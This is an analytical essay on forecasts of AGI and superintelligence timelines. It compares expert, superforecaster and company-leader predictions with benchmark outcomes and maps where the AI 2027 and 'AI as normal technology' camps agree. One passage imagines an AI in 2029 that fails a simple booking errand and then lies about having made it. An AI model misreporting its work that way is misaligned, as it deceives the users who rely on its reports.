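Forethought points out that it could also mean the past is a poor guide. Larger training runs may make new algorithms worth using, and today's largest runs are about a billion times the size of the 10^18 example. If an explosion began after computation had grown further, there might be far more left to discover. The figures also cover only pre-training, and nobody has properly measured the same effect for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress.

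The supply of chips could also grow. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 80% that AI's effect on chip production would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating progress. That would answer both objections about computation, but more slowly, because it requires building factories. It therefore supports forecasts of an explosion in the 2030s much better than forecasts of one in 2027.

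### From AI research to every other field

The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. For that to happen, a superhuman AI researcher would then have to produce a system that beats the best human experts at virtually everything else. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated how long steps like this would take if only people worked on the software, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the research.

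That method works only if faster research shortens the whole wait. Suppose human researchers would need eight years, and AI makes research 20 times as fast. The step then takes about five months. But if two of the eight years go on collecting data from hospitals, courts and offices, which no researcher can hurry, it takes 2.3 years:

6/20 + 2 = 2.3

Tadepalli says METR's findings have no bearing on this step. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think a lack of real-world data will then hold it back in other fields, so Anthropic's acceleration gives them no reason to change their minds. This argument is right about the evidence, and it weakens any forecast that goes directly from that acceleration to superintelligence.

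Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics but slow progress in messier fields. They wrote this in September, and developments in mathematics over the next two months fit their view well.

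The best answer to Tadepalli is that learning from little data is itself a problem in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning on the job. Such learning is possible, since a lawyer becomes an expert after reading far less text than an LLM is trained on. An AI that learned as efficiently would need only about as much experience as a human expert, and thousands of copies could gather it in parallel. If people could eventually find these algorithms, a superhuman AI researcher should find them sooner.

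This answer is persuasive about a true superhuman AI researcher, but less persuasive about the systems that have sped up Anthropic's work, which are strongest on well-specified tasks. These systems can work toward efficient learning only if someone can score it, and good scores may not carry over to real jobs. For example, GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC Prize's unfamiliar games but fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks.

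## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Many predictions about AI in 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, though forecasts of superintelligence cannot yet be. Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. Several bold predictions from company leaders did not come true on time. People who expected AI to have little effect on jobs and GDP by now have been right.

### Forecasts that were too slow

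In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public had expected. Nearly everyone had underestimated the pace, superforecasters and the public most of all. Company leaders were the main exception, and slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

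He was also assessing his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the hype, so he has some interest in finding that progress was fast. He joined the LEAP panel that August. By his count, three of his formal forecasts there fell within the range he gave, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. LEAP's own reports broadly support his conclusion about the experts.

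| Question | Median expert on LEAP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, later | 55% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
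| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Solved in autumn 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of unpublished maths problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. The best model scored 19% when LEAP asked for forecasts. The experts' forecast for 2025 was reasonable: the typical expert gave a middle range of 23–41%, and the result fell just inside it. Their longer-term forecasts were much less accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and a model passed that level more than four years early. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%.

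Todd says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but LEAP asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030. If 32% was his answer for 2025, he missed by about nine points rather than about 60. His forecast of 97% for 2030 was still much too slow.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, while Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so those scores correspond to five and eight problems solved. Earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecast was wrong on either score, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence of how far off it was.

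The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the 80% time horizon from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when collection began. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes. This was most of the growth the experts had expected for the whole year, but it exceeded only the public's median forecast of three hours. Todd had forecast six hours.

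The same survey asked when AI would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the best models' 80% horizon was about five hours in November 2026, as GPT-5's gap between the two horizons would imply, they need another

log₂(8 / 5) ≈ 0.7 doublings

That takes two and a half months at the recent rate and about five months at the old one. All three groups' forecasts would then have been too slow.

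On these questions, superforecasters did no worse than experts. Their forecasts were similar on FrontierMath and slightly higher on time horizons. A 2022 tournament, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, provides better evidence against superforecasters. Both groups forecast results on three AI benchmarks and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI reached in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

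The largest error was in forecasts of research mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, about 28 years later than it happened. LEAP's experts did better but gave it only a 10% chance by 2027, and Todd gave it 7%. One such event doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong, since one in ten events given that chance should happen.

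Some of the low answers also reflected the prize's rules rather than the mathematics. At least two years must pass between publishing a solution and winning the prize, and some panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. LEAP reports that panellists who gave higher answers often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and a rival company solved it a few months after that period ended.

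In one case bad data made a forecast look too slow. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%. LEAP had shown them a starting figure of 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. The panellists had therefore expected the share to double, but it grew only about 1.4-fold.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

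People who already expected AI to advance quickly were better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of them were readers of a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
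|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

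The survey respondents' FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, and closer than the one LEAP's experts made months later with more information. Their revenue forecast was much too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

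The scenario *AI 2027* also made many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that by February 2026 reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The idea behind such a "pace of progress" multiplier is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion that June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion.

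The overall estimate of the pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%.

Applying a multiplier of 0.65 to the pace of the rest of the scenario would delay its events for the start of 2027 to the end of that year. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months.

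| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

These dates assume a steady pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so they moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's later report on Anthropic is a reason to suspect that the pace has risen instead.

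The grading has some weaknesses. The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which forecast it is compared with. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The group also marked AI's uplift to research as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the uplift at the starting point. Finally, the group graded its own predictions, though it published the full list.

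*AI 2027* did well for a scenario that its authors meant to be on the fast side. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Predictions by well-known people

Confident public predictions have a worse record. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks, and only one of those five had come true.

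| Who | Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Came true |

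The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so its one in five success rate may understate how accurate forecasts usually are. It also gives the same verdict to a prediction that comes true three months late and one that never does. Yudkowsky's success came in a bet on one milestone against Paul Christiano. Losing that bet evidently didn't commit Christiano to late dates, since he now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

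Several verdicts depend on what the prediction meant. AI could write 90% of the code at one company long before it writes 90% of the world's. The Ledger marks Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar passage in *AI 2027* fairly accurate. The passage said that the AIs of 2025 would "function more like employees", and they cited the rapid growth of Claude Code, which was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025.

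Hinton's 2016 prediction combined a claim about technology with the advice that "people should stop training radiologists now." The advice was bad, because the number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023 and there is still a shortage. But the Ledger grades the whole prediction on employment, which doesn't show whether software can read scans better than a radiologist. Even if it can, a hospital may still need people to talk to doctors, handle unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

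Sceptics have also been clearly wrong, especially about mathematics. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in the field. Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". A month earlier, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, had said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the prize problems. An AI solved one of them about 16 months later.

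Optimists' mistakes are easier to identify than sceptics' because a prediction that AI will do something by 2025 can be checked on a known date, while a claim that AI is nowhere near doing it usually has no deadline. A list of dated predictions will therefore tend to contain more failures by optimists than by sceptics, even if both are wrong equally often.

### What cautious forecasters got right

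Cautious forecasters have done best on the economy. Todd writes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. In 2025 he predicted that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. Some expected it to jump as people lost jobs, but it barely rose.

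This success is weaker evidence for long timelines than it may seem, because someone can expect little change in 2026 and still expect AI to transform the economy in 2029, as Todd does. LEAP has a harder test under way. Its median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs to grow by only 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% on the earlier trend. A quarter of the experts expect the number to fall by more than 4%.

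Older forecasts show a similar contrast between ability and use. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published on Open Philanthropy's website but not representing the organisation's views, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Patel has similarly observed that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, though revenue may be a counterexample.

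AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged that, overall, the respondents had got the pace "just right". The large errors came later, mostly on tests of maths and programming.

### What a track record can prove

Todd's long list of misses is less evidence than it appears, because the questions overlap. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did that would have been too slow on FrontierMath, programming and time horizons for the same reason. If *n* questions each have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as

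*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Five questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2.

Benchmark scores also distort the size of a forecasting error. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. The same gain in ability might move a score from 3% to 8%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. A forecaster who misjudged ability by that much would seem nearly right in the first and last cases and badly wrong in the second. A fairer measure is how early or late the forecast was. By that measure, the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was at least four years late. Once models score 94%, though, the benchmark is of little use for distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones.

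Company leaders' need for money and staff may also push their dates earlier, but they decide where their companies' chips go, so they can help their own predictions come true. Their record suggests discounting their dates rather than ignoring them. If Todd's rule held over longer periods, a leader's predicted wait should be multiplied by a number between one and three. In early 2025, Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" was quite likely within two to three years, so the rule would put its arrival between 2027 and 2034. That range is too wide to be very useful, and nobody has shown that a rule for six-month predictions works for longer ones.

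LEAP's members have less reason to exaggerate. The Forecasting Research Institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year and awards prizes for accuracy. But the typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, compared with 90 minutes for the typical superforecaster. Todd says he rushed his own answers. Critics of AI also have audiences, which they may risk losing if they admit that the technology has improved.

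It is unclear whether people who forecast well one year ahead also forecast well ten years ahead, and the little evidence available is discouraging. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and people's accuracy on them did not correlate significantly with their views about long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

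Extending the current trend beat the individual forecasters in the tournament, and their combined forecast did no better than the trend. This supports extrapolating from trends, though the method did well partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* mentions a long-term study in which political experts also did worse than crude extrapolation. It adds that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods. But a regular trend in benchmark scores does not establish which score would amount to AGI.

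Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about how much benchmarks show about how close AGI is. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between them, and notes that people can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is. If both men predict next year's scores correctly, the results can't show which of them is right about AGI. More of the tournament's long-range questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

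## Where the camps agree and where they part

The camps disagree less than their headline dates suggest. Forecasters whose median dates are years apart often assign much of their probability to the same years. In November 2025, leading optimists and sceptics found that they had similar expectations for the next few years. Most of their remaining disagreement is about five questions of fact, and two people who differ modestly on each can arrive at dates decades apart.

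### Medians that hide an overlap

In August 2026 three co-authors of the AI Futures Model forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland and colleagues published these dates:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

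The 10% dates fall within five months of each other, the medians within 26 months and the 90% dates within 40 years. The three nearly agree on how soon the automated coder could arrive and disagree mainly about how long it might take if progress stalls.

All three ranges include the 34 months from June 2027 to April 2030. The next table shows roughly how much probability each forecaster gives to that period, assuming it is spread evenly between the published dates. Halstead's column also uses his 60% chance of arrival by January 2030.

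| Automated coder arrives | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2027 | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| June 2027 to April 2030 | 60% | 43% | 40% |
| After April 2030 | 10% | 39% | 50% |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are the furthest apart, but they still overlap by about 60%, which is the sum of the smaller of their two figures in each row (10 + 40 + 10). If the automated coder arrived in January 2029, it would be at about the 69th percentile of Kokotajlo's forecast and the 35th of Lifland's, so its arrival then would not show that either forecast was wrong.

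METR's report on Anthropic overtook these forecasts in November, but the same thing happens between camps. Take Kokotajlo's and Erdil's chances of AI greatly improving itself on a fixed supply of chips within three years as 50% and 15%. If three years pass and it hasn't happened, an observer who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in Erdil only to

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50) ≈ 63%

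Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from different definitions of AGI, and some from forecasting different events. Mowshowitz points out that one person may be estimating the time until an AI has a certain ability, another the time until it changes the physical world, and a third the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome.

### A most likely year mistaken for a median

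Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its forecast in *AI 2027*. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project published a correction in January. The newspapers had compared 2027, which the project considered the *most likely* year when it published the scenario, with *median* estimates from its new model. The most likely year had been earlier than the median, so this comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

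The table compares the medians for AGI, defined here as top-expert-dominating AI, with the change a reader would see by counting from 2027. A forecast of a given year counts as the middle of that year, which is also the project's convention.

| | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Real change | Change counted from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
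| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

Some newspapers also took the forecast at the top of the model's website to be Kokotajlo's, when it was based on Lifland's estimates. Others implied that the team had been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* in November saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built and that their median forecasts were later than 2027.

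The papers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The project also conceded that it had not shown its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's estimates.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have converged since 2021, almost entirely because Lifland moved to earlier dates. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060. By January 2024 their medians were 2027 and 2038, and two years later they were about four years apart.

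### What optimists and sceptics signed together

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, held a two-day workshop at which people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was there, then brought together Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team. They set out 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November.

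Several points concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The first five points are forecasts, and each side added its own reservations.

| Both sides agreed that | Narayanan and Kapoor's view | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's view |
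|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI | Their framework may stay useful if strong AGI comes gradually | AI may stop being normal somewhat sooner |
| Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | Building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace | It will more likely than not arrive within the decade |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | High scores don't mean that the real work will be easy to automate | Some benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research |
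| AI may still be unreliable at simple errands at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Fixing the unreliability will probably take much longer than ten years | It will probably take less than ten years |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies | Something more important than any earlier technology will quickly follow |

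Their example of a simple errand is booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not send the customer to London. They thought an AI in 2029 might still fail that badly and then lie about having made the booking.

The other six points concern policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations.
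- AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits.
- Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- An intelligence explosion in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Both sides could sign these because none of them depends on a date for AGI.

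The five thought AI might master even ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, but GPT-6 did so in September 2026. A year later, the agreement about 2029 no longer holds. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted it "only barely" at the time, when their median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance of a very similar milestone before 2028. All five also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The recent mathematical proofs make that doubtful, although people chose most of the problems.

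They also agreed that partial automation of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so", because another part of the process would become the bottleneck. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, that prediction looks too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a doubling at one company, on well-specified tasks, is still the kind of gain a normal technology brings.

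Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Each view rests on its own account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes pieces from both risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong wholesale. They also described how conversations with the *AI 2027* team break down. When asked what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think detailed scenarios so far ahead mean much.

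This fits the joint statement, because two different theories can predict the same next few years. The warning about inconsistency is less convincing, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person can accept their case about the economy and reject their case about safety. Scott Alexander's forecast of fairly early AGI followed by slow adoption, for instance, is not contradictory.

### People who hold part of each view

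Tadepalli accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that superintelligence will follow in 2027. Patel thinks today's models are far from able to automate office work, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. Both see large gaps in what current models can do, but they differ over whether automated researchers would quickly close those gaps.

Narayanan concedes more about AI's abilities than one might expect from a "sceptic". In September 2026 he commented on an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research AI does. He predicted that even full automation of the *tasks* in most cognitive jobs would cause no abrupt change, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He pointed to programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers and release software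 only moderately faster.

He doubts that more productive researchers will necessarily mean faster progress. By most measures, he writes, science as a whole has slowed even as individual scientists have produced more. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. An optimist can answer that AI research has an unusually direct test of progress, since researchers can measure whether a new model performs better, although that depends on how good the benchmarks are.

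### Five questions of fact

The table gives each camp's typical answers to the questions that most affect when people expect AGI and superintelligence. Individuals often disagree with their camp on one or two of these questions.

| Question | Optimists | Moderates | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to work that is hard to check? | Well enough to automate AI research | Partly, and with a delay | Poorly; benchmark scores are a weak guide to real jobs |
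| Will AI soon learn on the job as people do? | Yes; automated researchers will find out how | Probably, but it may take years | Only slowly through real use, or with a different design from LLMs |
| Will a shortage of computation hold back automated research? | Not soon enough to prevent a rapid acceleration | Quite possibly, after some speedup | People will be a bottleneck however many chips there are |
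| Would AI that excels at AI research soon excel at everything else? | Yes, perhaps within a year | Perhaps not, because other fields lack data | No; it needs long contact with the real world |
| How fast will organisations adopt AI that can do the work? | Within a few years | In about a decade | Over decades |

Past trends can't easily settle the question about computation. 80,000 Hours describes how developers have repeatedly scaled up one method until the gains shrank, then found another, moving from pre-training to training on human preferences and then to reasoning. The researcher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning for reasoning may use computation only a millionth as efficiently as pre-training did. His estimate suggests that the gains from this method will run out too, but it doesn't show whether developers will find the next one in time.

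### How small differences multiply

The wait for a milestone depends on how much progress is still needed and how fast it comes:

wait = progress still needed / pace of progress

Suppose AI could do all office work in two years if nothing got in the way. A doubter thinks that hard-to-check work makes the necessary progress 1.5 times as large, and that learning on the job makes it 1.5 times as large again. She also thinks that scarce computation cuts the pace to two-thirds, and that slow data collection in other fields cuts it to two-thirds again. Each of these four obstacles makes the wait 1.5 times as long, so together they give

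2 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 10 years

The next table varies the size of the obstacles, counting from December 2026.

| Each of the four obstacles makes the wait | Total wait | AI can do all office work |
|---|---|---|
| No longer | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| 1.25 times as long | 4.9 years | Late 2031 |
| 1.5 times as long | 10 years | Early 2037 |
| Twice as long | 32 years | End of 2058 |

The starting figure of two years is only an illustration, but the spread is about as wide as the range of published forecasts. Adoption time widens it further. If offices take two years to adopt the AI in the first row and 30 years to adopt the AI in the last, AI does the work by 2030 in the first case and by 2088 in the last.

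A person who accepts only two of the four obstacles, and thinks each doubles the wait, gets eight years, or the end of 2034. If people judged each obstacle independently, this date would be the most common, because six of the 16 ways to accept or reject the obstacles lead to it. Only one leads to 2028, and only one to 2058. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions that reinforce one another, and someone who doubts one kind of progress often doubts the others. This makes very early and very late dates more common than they would be if the judgments were independent.

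The delays multiply only if the obstacles are separate and each one slows the whole process. Some delays could overlap, since hospitals and law firms could collect data while researchers wait for chips. If four obstacles would each double a two-year wait, the total would be four years if the delays ran side by side, instead of 32 if they multiplied. One discovery might also remove several obstacles, since an AI that learned from a few examples would be better at learning on the job and would need less data from other fields. Optimists tend to expect such breakthroughs, while many sceptics expect that researchers will have to overcome each obstacle separately.
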